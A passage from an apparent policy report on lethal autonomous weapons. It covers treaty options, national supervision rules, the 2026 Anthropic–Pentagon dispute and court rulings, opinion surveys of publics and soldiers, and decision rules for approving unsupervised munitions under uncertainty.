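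Governments have accepted treaties with weak verification before. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors and has held up well, but armies never wanted those lasers much. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. Weak verification matters most when cheating brings a large advantage. A treaty would therefore be less credible for weapons that hunt lorries or troops at the front than for uses that careful armies have less reason to want, such as an unsupervised weapon in a city far from any fighting.

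Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons after more than ten years of talks, and opponents of a treaty also raise this as an objection. But drafters do not necessarily need a perfect definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its subject largely by purpose, so the same chemical can be lawful in a factory and banned in an artillery shell. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly regulate what commanders do, for example by forbidding them to launch any weapon that will select people as targets without a person's approval, whatever the weapon's software is called. Governments would then argue about particular launches, as they already do about proportionality.

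The military objection to a ban is that a country at war cannot safely give up a useful weapon while its enemy keeps it. The history of landmines offers evidence for and against this. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines, other states agreed on a ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Most countries joined, and even some that did not join reduced their use of mines. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which had given up mines when they felt reasonably safe, moved to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

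A treaty could reassure governments that worry about being the only ones to comply by letting a state suspend some limits against an enemy that breaks them. Many states joined the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons on roughly those terms. But such a clause would be a poor way to protect civilians, who could lose protection because of a violation they did not commit. Drafters could allow suspension for attacks on warships or missiles at sea and rule it out wherever civilians are likely to be present.

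A treaty that the great powers reject might still be worth having. It could stop companies in member states from supplying parts, make allies reluctant to take part in joint operations, and give soldiers in those countries a clear reason to refuse. It would have little effect on the front in Ukraine. It would matter most to the many countries that have not yet bought such weapons and would be deciding for the first time what to allow.

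### How easily a government could set each rule aside

| Rule | Legal force | Would it prevent an unsupervised launch? |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Binding on every state | Only if the launch is unlawful for other reasons, such as civilians in the area |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon; the deputy secretary can waive the senior review | No, once the officials have signed |
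| Senate committee's draft of June 2026 | None unless enacted | Possibly, depending on what "allow for supervision" means |
| Ukraine's human-verification rule | Binding on its forces, but the government can change it | Yes, if crews obey it |
| Britain's 2022 policy | Political | No, if people have set adequate limits beforehand |
| China's 2018 position | Political | Hardly ever, given its definition |
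| General Assembly resolution of 2025 | Political | No |
| CCW instrument due in 2028 | Undecided | Unknown |

The law of war is the only rule in the table that no government can lawfully waive, and it does not mention supervision. Governments made most of the rules on supervision for themselves and can relax them when they feel threatened, which is also when their commanders most want to use these weapons. An act of the US Congress would be harder to undo than a directive, because the president could not repeal it alone, but it would bind only American forces.

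For an American commander, the practical obstacle to sending an unlinked munition into the valley is getting signatures from a few senior officials, or one signature in an emergency. This can take months in peacetime but could take an afternoon in wartime if the officials already want to approve it.

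## Companies, soldiers and the public

Senior officials who approve an unsupervised weapon still need companies to build it and soldiers to launch it. An elected government also needs voters to tolerate it. In 2026 an American AI company refused to let the military use its product for autonomous killing, and the government's response is the best evidence so far of how much such a refusal can achieve.

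### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic makes the language model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

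The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, mostly from facts that neither side contests. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

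The objection about weapons would therefore no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough. But Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so good test results might not have ended the objection.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel a company to supply what national defence needs. The two threats contradict each other, because together they imply that the company is both a danger and indispensable.

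Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The Department of Defense formally designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" on 3 March. This label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

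Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and complained that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that, in a December meeting, the company had said officials would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. This was probably his best practical point, since a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to respond.

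### How one court ruled for Anthropic and another against it

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | One district judge, Rita Lin | Three appeals judges, divided 2–1 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on sensitive military information systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
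| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She found that once the Pentagon has installed Claude on its systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. By then the government no longer relied on the danger that Anthropic would interfere during an operation, and argued instead that it might deliver a sabotaged update. Lin found no basis for that fear either. The day after the designation became final, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

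The appeals court in Washington accepted much more of the government's case. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to blacklist the company for refusing to let its products be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

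Both rulings can stand because they concern separate orders under separate laws, and neither court can overrule the other. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The judges still disagree about whether the government was punishing the company for its opinions, a question that does not depend on which law applies.

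On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

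### Whether a supplier may limit what an elected government does

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He adds that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that if Anthropic may rule out autonomous weapons, another supplier might later refuse to help defend an ally whose politics it dislikes. According to Lawfare, the government was also concerned that undisclosed guardrails, built to suit a company's private morality, could endanger soldiers and civilians.

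Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its strongest argument is that the maker of a product often knows its limits best. An aircraft manufacturer states a maximum load for the same reason, although an air force may decide to exceed it in an emergency and take the risk itself. "All lawful uses" is also a loose standard for autonomous weapons, because neither the law of war nor the Pentagon's directive requires a person to watch each strike.

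Thayer and Lin both accept that a company may refuse to sell, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. They disagree about sales with conditions attached. The government has a strong case against hidden limits and limits that a company can reinterpret during a battle, but a weaker one against a fixed limit written into a contract, because officials can read it before they sign and plan around it.

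At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This argument helps Anthropic because, if it is true, the Pentagon would also struggle to show that such a model could safely choose whom to kill.

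### What other companies accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcements. The contract language OpenAI published allowed the model to be used for all lawful purposes. Its ban on the model directing autonomous weapons by itself applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Pentagon policy lets officials approve a weapon that nobody supervises, the ban rules out little that the policy allows. OpenAI relied more on a technical limit, saying its models would run only in the cloud, which would keep them off a munition that has lost its communications link. In a leaked memorandum to Anthropic staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

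Google has moved further than OpenAI. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract for Maven, the Pentagon's project for analysing drone footage with AI. Other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into targeting software. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, and describes an intimate relationship between the military and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. It is fair to include Anthropic, because it refused only two uses out of a great many.

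A single company can therefore delay the Pentagon but probably not stop it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the replacement of Anthropic was nearly complete, about six months after the designation. A supplier has more leverage if it offers something its rivals lack. In April, while the government still called Anthropic a security risk, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

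If every leading developer refused, the Pentagon would have a much harder time removing human supervision from weapons. But each could win the others' contracts by giving in, and the government could still try to compel them. Employees may be harder to replace than companies. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

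Makers of large language models also have little control over the weapons that are closest to killing without supervision. The drones that hunt lorries in Ukraine need only a cheap onboard computer. Many small firms can build the guidance modules, and some exist only to do so. Nvidia presumably never agreed to the use of its module in the Zaporizhzhia drone. A refusal by Anthropic or OpenAI would matter more for target lists and battle planning, where an army needs software that can read thousands of reports.

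### What people in nine countries think

Companies and politicians pay some attention to what the public will accept. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 people that the polling company Ipsos carried out in January 2026. It covered 1,000 people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much the AI did by itself.

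| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Provides information | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Recommends an action to people | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

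In every country, people on average supported the non-lethal uses more than the lethal ones. The gap was widest in Europe and narrower in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the AI did more by itself. The system that destroys enemy units without human intervention came last in all nine countries, but its average rating was below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

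The question's wording probably made the system sound more acceptable than a real one would be. It described a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units" and mentioned neither civilians nor mistakes. Jungherr and colleagues expect that people with moral objections to autonomous killing would object more strongly to an offensive weapon. The question also left open whether anyone could switch the system off, so the answers do not show how much people value a supervisor with a veto.

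An earlier poll suggests stronger opposition. In a 28-country Ipsos survey commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and published in 2021, 61 per cent opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. The two results are hard to compare because the Ipsos survey asked for a yes or no on a whole class of weapons, while the other asked how appropriate a particular defence system was.

People's ratings of AI's benefits to society best predicted their support for the six uses. Each additional point in that rating went with 0.45 points more support. Willingness to use military force came next, at 0.17 points. People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were no less supportive of the six uses overall, but they objected more to the autonomous lethal system. Surprisingly, people who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive of military AI. They may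 think that their own country needs a dangerous technology if its enemies will have it, but a one-time survey cannot show whether that is the reason.

The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where opinion may matter most. In the nine countries it covered, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support. A government that wants to know whether its voters would accept such weapons will therefore find much larger differences among them than between the average views of different countries.

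### How easily opinion moves

Survey experiments test how firm these opinions are by giving randomly chosen groups different information. In a 2016 article in *Research & Politics*, Michael Horowitz found that Americans' opposition depended heavily on context. They became more supportive when he told them that other countries were developing such weapons, or that the weapons would protect American troops better than the alternatives. Jungherr and colleagues cite newer work by DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel that also links support to what people believe rivals are doing.

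Public attitudes also depend on accuracy. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka varied what Americans read about the weapons' errors. They found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought the machine more error-prone than a human-operated system, and found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove opposition. This weakens Sparrow's suggestion that public hostility shows people regard such weapons as contemptuous of human life, since many seem to object because they think the weapons will hit the wrong target. It also makes surveys an unreliable guide to the "public conscience" of the Martens clause.

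Respondents in an experiment have to accept the researcher's claim that the machine is accurate, but a government would have to convince the public despite critics, using test results it may not want to publish. If a malfunctioning drone committed a massacre that was widely filmed, it could undo years of reassurance.

In peacetime, public opinion can influence whether a government buys unsupervised weapons or joins a treaty against them. Campaigners helped bring about the ban on anti-personnel mines this way. Voters have much less influence once a war starts, because the enemy's weapons are then real rather than hypothetical, the army keeps its weapons' settings secret, and few people choose a party based on how drones select targets. The experiments suggest that many people who oppose unsupervised weapons would change their minds under those conditions.

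### What soldiers think, and what they could refuse

Researchers have surveyed soldiers much less often than civilians. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019 and found widespread reluctance to deploy alongside robots that could decide by themselves to use lethal force. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges and reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that some of them supported adopting AI weapons they did not trust. Cadets have not commanded anyone in battle, and hardly any officer in these surveys can have used an unsupervised weapon, so their answers are partly guesses about how they would feel.

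How soldiers use a machine's advice in experiments may be more informative than what they say about it. The West Point cadets and Israeli personnel in the experiments described earlier were fairly wary of such advice. But a person made the final decision in both experiments, so neither measured willingness to launch a weapon that decides alone.

Former heads of the American armed services and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case in Washington. The brief is weak evidence of soldiers' views on autonomous weapons, because the people who filed it chose to take part and no longer serve, and because the case was about the government's power to punish a supplier.

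Soldiers who openly refuse are unlikely to stop a government from using unsupervised weapons. Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and an order to launch an unsupervised munition at military radars in an empty desert would probably be lawful. The weapons also need few operators, so an army could look for a small number of willing crews.

Senior officers have more influence because they write the requirements for new weapons and advise on whether to buy them. In the United States, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could refuse to approve a weapon during the review required by Directive 3000.09, but the president could replace him or the Pentagon could waive the review.

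Crews can also choose not to use a weapon they distrust, or keep it in the mode that waits for their approval. They can do this without disobeying orders as long as commanders leave the choice to them. It is easier for a crew with a good alternative, such as fibre-optic drones. A crew that has run out of those and faces heavy jamming may have to choose between an unsupervised strike and no strike.

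## What decision-makers do not know

A minister deciding whether to approve the unsupervised munition in the valley example will have many doubts. Better tests could settle some of them. Others depend on what an enemy does next, what the minister thinks is right, or what a word means. People often confuse these kinds of doubt.

### Risk, uncertainty, values and vague words

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. He thought the two so different that a measurable uncertainty was in effect "not an uncertainty at all", as Econlib quotes him. According to SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty*, Knight and John Maynard Keynes both believed that unmeasurable uncertainty was everywhere in business and finance. Such uncertainty is surely at least as common in war.

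The chance that a munition will mistake a school bus for a tank is a risk that testers can measure by driving buses past it and counting its errors. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes an imaginary weapon that recognises enemy armoured vehicles 99 per cent of the time but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. If several such weapons detect seven buses between them, and their errors are independent, the chance that they attack at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. An army can act on such a figure, and the article suggests flying at night, when school buses are usually empty, and keeping the weapon away from schools. But in a war, a bus on the road at night may be carrying families to safety, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

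Decision-makers do not know how the enemy will adapt once it has captured a few of the munitions. It may weld cages onto its vehicles, build decoys or move troops in school buses. This is uncertainty because there is no long series of similar cases from which to calculate a probability, so an analyst who puts the chance of troops in buses at 30 per cent is only guessing.

Two ministers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether it is acceptable to endanger one bus to destroy fifty tanks, because they value the lives and the tanks differently. The American directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", so two officials who know exactly what the crew will do might still disagree about whether setting a search area and a time limit counts. The Pentagon could settle that question by writing a definition, without learning anything new about the weapon.

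Many estimates fall between risk and guesswork. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, therefore propose grading the knowledge behind each probability as strong, medium or weak. In their illustrative grid, a major harm counts as a low risk if its probability is below 20 per cent and as a high risk if it is between 20 and 40 per cent. When the knowledge behind a low figure is weak, regulators could treat the risk as one band higher. This would stop officials from relying on a small number that came from a poor test. However, the bands are far too wide for weapons, because a one-in-ten chance of attacking a school bus would count as a low risk if the test data were good.

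Blanchard and colleagues treat how much risk to accept as a separate question, whose answer depends on a community's values and aims. They would leave it to a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, but they admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the community when the rules are meant for the whole world.

*Autonomy and uncertainty* (Bhuta and Pantazopoulos, 2016) identified three uncertainties in the debate: what autonomy means, when autonomous weapons would arrive, and how they would behave in disordered, fast-changing surroundings. The drones in Ukraine have largely settled the question of when. Governments still disagree about the definition, and the weapons' behaviour remains hard to predict.

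### Five groups of unknowns

| What is unknown | Evidence that would reduce the doubt | Who holds it | Could it arrive before the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the machine will perform | Error rates for each kind of vehicle, including civilian ones, and records of real strikes | Manufacturers and armies | Test results could; results against new enemy tricks come only after use |
| How well people would have done instead | Error rates of crews and supervisors on similar missions | Armies, if they count | Yes, within months of starting to count |
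| What the law requires and how a court would rule | Legal reviews, a treaty text, judgments | Government lawyers, negotiators, courts | Legal advice could; the CCW instrument is due in 2028; a judgment comes only after a disputed strike |
| Which moral objections are sound | Arguments, and facts that bear on some of their premises | Nobody in particular | The arguments are already available, but agreement is unlikely |
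| How rivals will respond | Their orders, software settings and plans | Rival governments, which may not have decided | Some could, through spying or talks; the actual response comes later |

An army could reduce its doubts about both the machine and people. While crews choose targets in the usual way, the software could search the same pictures and record what it would have attacked. The army would then have to find out what each vehicle was, because either the crew or the software may be wrong when they disagree. This would put nobody in extra danger, but the army would learn least about roads beyond radio range, where it has no crews' decisions for comparison and most wants an unsupervised weapon.

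More data may not settle the legal doubts. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that is not in the rule of distinction. So two lawyers could accept the same error rate and still disagree about whether the weapon is lawful. The CCW talks may eventually narrow that disagreement, but Løvold notes that the legal status of the planned instrument is not settled. A government that buys munitions in 2027 therefore cannot know whether it will be free to use them in 2030.

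Research on these questions can also go out of date before it is published. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) examined ethical concerns about military AI for the US Air Force, using interviews with 29 experts, a survey of about 2,500 Americans, and a review of Chinese and Russian plans. The researchers delivered the study in October 2018, but RAND did not release it until 2020, with a warning that it no longer described the current state of the subject.

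The experts disagreed about how fast military AI would develop. Morgan and colleagues considered rapid advance, long stagnation and steady progress, and thought steady progress the most likely, which would have given governments time to work out safeguards. AI in general has since advanced much faster, and the safeguards have not kept up.

The study divides the dangers into ethical, operational and strategic risks. This is a useful checklist, but it does not separate doubts that evidence could settle from those it could not. For example, the ethical risks include both breaking the law of war, which better sensors could help prevent, and violating human dignity, which they could not.

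Rivals are hard to predict. Morgan and colleagues reasoned that no leader wants an unreliable weapon, and that China and Russia might worry about this even more than other countries because their leaders value central control. That was sensible, but Russia's use of unlinked, badly steered drones over Zaporizhzhia counts against it, if the Ukrainian experts are right about them.

The study also recommends that American weapons normally wait for a person's approval, but that US forces be able to use full autonomy if an enemy does. A rival that learns of this advice may prepare a fully autonomous mode of its own. Because the rival's response depends partly on what it expects the United States to do, even perfect spying could not reveal that response in advance.

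### Contingent and principled obstacles

An obstacle is contingent if better technology or procedures could remove it, and principled if it would remain no matter how well the machine performed. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) makes nearly the same distinction, between doubts about what the weapons can do and ethical arguments that "transcend technology".

| Obstacle | Class | Reason |
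|---|---|---|
| The software mistakes civilians for fighters | Contingent | Engineers can improve it, and commanders can use it where there are no civilians |
| The commander's judgment is out of date when the weapon strikes | Contingent | A shorter search reduces the delay |
| The weapon fails in untested conditions | Contingent | Harder trials and narrower limits help, though the enemy keeps changing the conditions |
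| No court or government answers for a wrongful death | Contingent | Launch records and state liability would help |
| The weapon attacks friendly troops, or nobody can recall it | Contingent | Better identification and better links would help |
| Automated forces start a war by accident | Contingent | Rivals can agree on cautious settings and keep to them |
| Governments, companies and voters resist | Mostly contingent | Many object because they expect mistakes or fear losing an advantage |
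| A person must judge whether an attack is lawful, as the ICRC reads the law | Principled | Better software can inform that judgment but not replace it |
| Nobody decides that this particular person should die | Principled | An accurate machine does not change this |
| The weapons would never refuse to carry out a massacre | Principled | Greater accuracy makes this worse |

A contingent obstacle may still last for decades, and engineers may never build recognition software that a determined enemy cannot fool. Sometimes overcoming an obstacle to removing human supervision also removes the reason for doing so. For example, a radio link that nobody could jam would let a commander recall the munition, but it would also let somebody supervise it.

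How long a government should keep a law requiring human control depends partly on whether the case for it rests on technical faults or on principle. Walker's case rests mostly on technical faults, which justify the law for as long as they last. A permanent law would need either a principled objection or a good reason to think that engineers will never fix the faults. Walker calls them "fundamental", which gives some support for a permanent law, but the progress of AI since 2019 makes such predictions risky.

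Passing 30,000 trials would answer only the moral objections that assume the munition will make mistakes. A minister who announced that the trials had answered all the moral objections would be wrong, because they do not address the belief that a person should decide whether a soldier dies. Campaigners make the opposite mistake if they argue that a machine will kill more civilians because it is wrong to let it kill. The machine may be very accurate and still be wrong to use. The lives it saves may outweigh a sound moral objection without showing that the objection is mistaken.

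The lawyers Bhuta and Pantazopoulos warn against defining an autonomous weapon as one that finds and attacks targets by itself while obeying all the rules, which they call a "fantastic ideal type". Under this definition, the only question left is whether the weapon offends against human dignity. A lawyer who has to judge its legality can say only that it is lawful if the engineers' claims are true, and nobody asks what standards its design, testing and approval should have met. Imagining a flawless weapon is useful for isolating moral objections, but it is a poor guide to buying a real one because it leaves out those standards.

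Even survey researchers find it hard to distinguish the two kinds of objection. Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition with three statements, one of which was that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Someone who objects only because the weapons might hit civilians could easily agree with that statement.

### Why the evidence is skewed

Armies keep most strikes and failures secret, partly because an enemy could exploit the information and partly because failures are embarrassing. The companies that build the systems "fiercely protect their commercial secrets", as Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts it. Ministers can see more than the public, but much of their information comes from officers and suppliers who want the programme to continue.

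The cases that become public are unrepresentative. Manufacturers advertise their successes. In RUSI's podcast *Autonomous Systems and The Future of Warfare*, Walker and the political theorist Elke Schwarz argue that AI weapons are often marketed as revolutionary when their effectiveness in real use remains uncertain. Campaigners publicise the worst cases. Even if both groups describe every case accurately, they may give a false idea of how the weapons usually perform.

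Where a weapon lands also affects what people learn about it. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia became known in detail because the drones came down where Ukrainian investigators could collect the wreckage. If a Ukrainian drone killed a family far behind the Russian front, the wreckage would be in Russian hands, and few people in the West would trust Russia's account.

Decision-makers know least about strikes made under jamming, because a drone with no radio link cannot report what it hit. Suppose an army sends 100 such drones to hunt military lorries, and scouts later find 30 burnt-out military lorries and two burnt-out civilian cars, each hit by one drone. About 6 per cent of the known strikes were wrong, but nobody knows what happened to the other 68 drones. The army made two wrong strikes if they all crashed in fields, and 70 if they all hit civilian vehicles that somebody has since towed away.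 The true number is probably much closer to two, but the army cannot show this.

Outsiders may be unable to count the strikes made without human supervision. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) expects armies to prefer weapons that can work either autonomously or by remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, only the people who chose the setting know whether a person picked the target. The article considers this awkward for the objection that autonomous killing violates human dignity, because most violations would be invisible, though it accepts that they would still be violations. The secrecy is at least as much of a problem for anyone who claims that autonomous weapons have a good record, because outsiders cannot tell which strikes were autonomous.

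### Borrowing from environmental law

Bhuta and Pantazopoulos look to international environmental law for ways to deal with these doubts. Governments have long had to decide about dams, factories and reactors whose harm to neighbouring countries nobody could calculate. Environmental law therefore imposes some duties before any harm occurs, such as assessing a project's likely effects across the border. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos argue that states could already consider principles from this field when they review a new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A reviewer who did so would have to examine both what the developers had proved and what they had failed to find out.

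The comparison with dams is limited because an army intends to harm its enemy, while a government that builds a dam does not want to flood its neighbour. The government can also consult the people downstream, whereas an army can hardly show its plans to the enemy's civilians. Article 36 itself gives reviewers few instructions, and Blanchard and colleagues doubt that it is suitable, in its present form, for enforcing limits on risk.

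Even so, such a review would make someone list the unknowns while the army could still address them. For the munition in the valley, the list might include how it reacts to buses at night, what the village's traffic is like after a battle, and whether anyone will be able to find out what it hit.

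## How to decide while these questions are open

A minister with such a list still has to approve or refuse the munition. Suppose advisers estimate how many avoidable deaths each choice would cause in a year. They count civilians and friendly troops the weapon kills by mistake, and soldiers who die because a strike comes too late or never comes. They estimate that keeping supervision would lead to 30 deaths, while removing it would lead to 10 if the weapon is reliable and 130 if it is not.

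The numbers are invented, and the division into two cases is too neat. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to treating reliability as a simple measure, and a real weapon might be reliable in a desert but not in a town. The example still shows how people who agree on all the estimates can reach different decisions.

### Expected deaths, the worst case and regret

The minister could choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. This means multiplying the deaths in each case by the probability of that case and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls the general form of this calculation the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. If p is the chance that the weapon is reliable, then:

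expected deaths after removal = 10p + 130(1 − p) = 130 − 120p

Removing supervision leads to fewer expected deaths than the 30 from keeping it only if p, the probability that the weapon is reliable, is more than five in six, or about 83 per cent. The threshold is high because wrongly removing supervision is much worse than wrongly keeping it. Removing it from an unreliable weapon leads to 100 extra deaths, while keeping it on a reliable one leads to 20, and 100 / (100 + 20) is five in six. An army in a desperate war might face different numbers. If keeping supervision led to 70 deaths instead of 30, either mistake would lead to 60 extra deaths, and removal would be the better choice if the weapon was more likely than not to be reliable.

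A more cautious minister could compare only the worst outcomes, 30 deaths with supervision and 130 without, and keep supervision. This rule is attractive when nobody can estimate the probabilities, because it doesn't use them. But it would also keep supervision if the weapon were 99.9 per cent certain to be reliable, even though removing it would then save nearly 20 lives a year on average.

Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the number of extra deaths compared with the best choice in hindsight. Keeping supervision leads to a regret of 20 if the weapon turns out to be reliable, and removing it leads to a regret of 100 if the weapon turns out to be unreliable. The minister would again keep supervision, but for a better reason, because this rule also includes the deaths that keeping supervision can cause.

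Expected deaths are the best guide if the estimated probability that the weapon is reliable can be trusted. Often it can't, because test results apply only to conditions like those of the tests, and nobody can calculate how an enemy will adapt. One adviser might put the probability at 80 per cent and another at 90. Removing supervision would lead to 34 expected deaths on the first estimate and 22 on the second, so the decision would depend on which adviser the minister believed.

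### What a limited trial is worth

The army could first run a limited trial, using a few munitions on one stretch of the front and inspecting every strike afterwards. Suppose the trial costs 5 lives and reveals the truth. The army then removes supervision if the weapon is reliable and keeps it otherwise. At a 90 per cent chance of reliability:

expected deaths with the trial = 5 + (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 30) = 17

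| Option | Deaths if reliable | Deaths if unreliable | Expected deaths at 90% | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep supervision | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Remove it now | 10 | 130 | 22 | 130 | 100 |
| Perfect trial first | 15 | 35 | 17 | 35 | 5 |
| Trial that passes an unreliable weapon one time in five | 15 | 55 on average | 19 | 135 | 25 on average |

The trial can be the right choice even though it is never the best one in hindsight, since the army could always have saved 5 lives by guessing correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, even though she knows one of the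 others is better.

The trial also makes the exact probability less important. It has the fewest expected deaths at any chance of reliability between 25 and 95 per cent, so the adviser who said 80 and the one who said 90 could both recommend it. Minimising regret also favours the trial. Only the worst-case rule favours keeping supervision, with 30 deaths against the trial's 35, because it doesn't count the benefit of what the army might learn.

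A real trial would sometimes give the wrong result. If it passes one in five unreliable weapons, expected deaths rise from 17 to 19, still fewer than if supervision were removed at once. If it passes half of all unreliable weapons, that advantage disappears. The regret rule again favours keeping supervision even at the one-in-five error rate. An enemy who changes tactics after the trial creates the same problem as a faulty trial, because the weapon has passed but is no longer reliable.

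The people killed in a trial of unsupervised weapons have not agreed to take part, so an army should first learn as much as it can by running the software alongside its crews without letting it fire.

### Option value

Economists since Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) have explained why it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open. In the simple version in Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, but land left alone can still be developed later, when the benefits are better known. An analyst who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their average will undervalue waiting. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, Fisher included, have made this mistake.

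Option value is the difference that learning makes. For benefits, its form is:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left-hand term is the average result if the decision-maker learns the truth before choosing. The right-hand term is the result of choosing the option that looks better on average. The difference cannot be negative, because someone who learns the truth can still make the choice they would have made without it. The difference does not depend on the decision-maker disliking risk.

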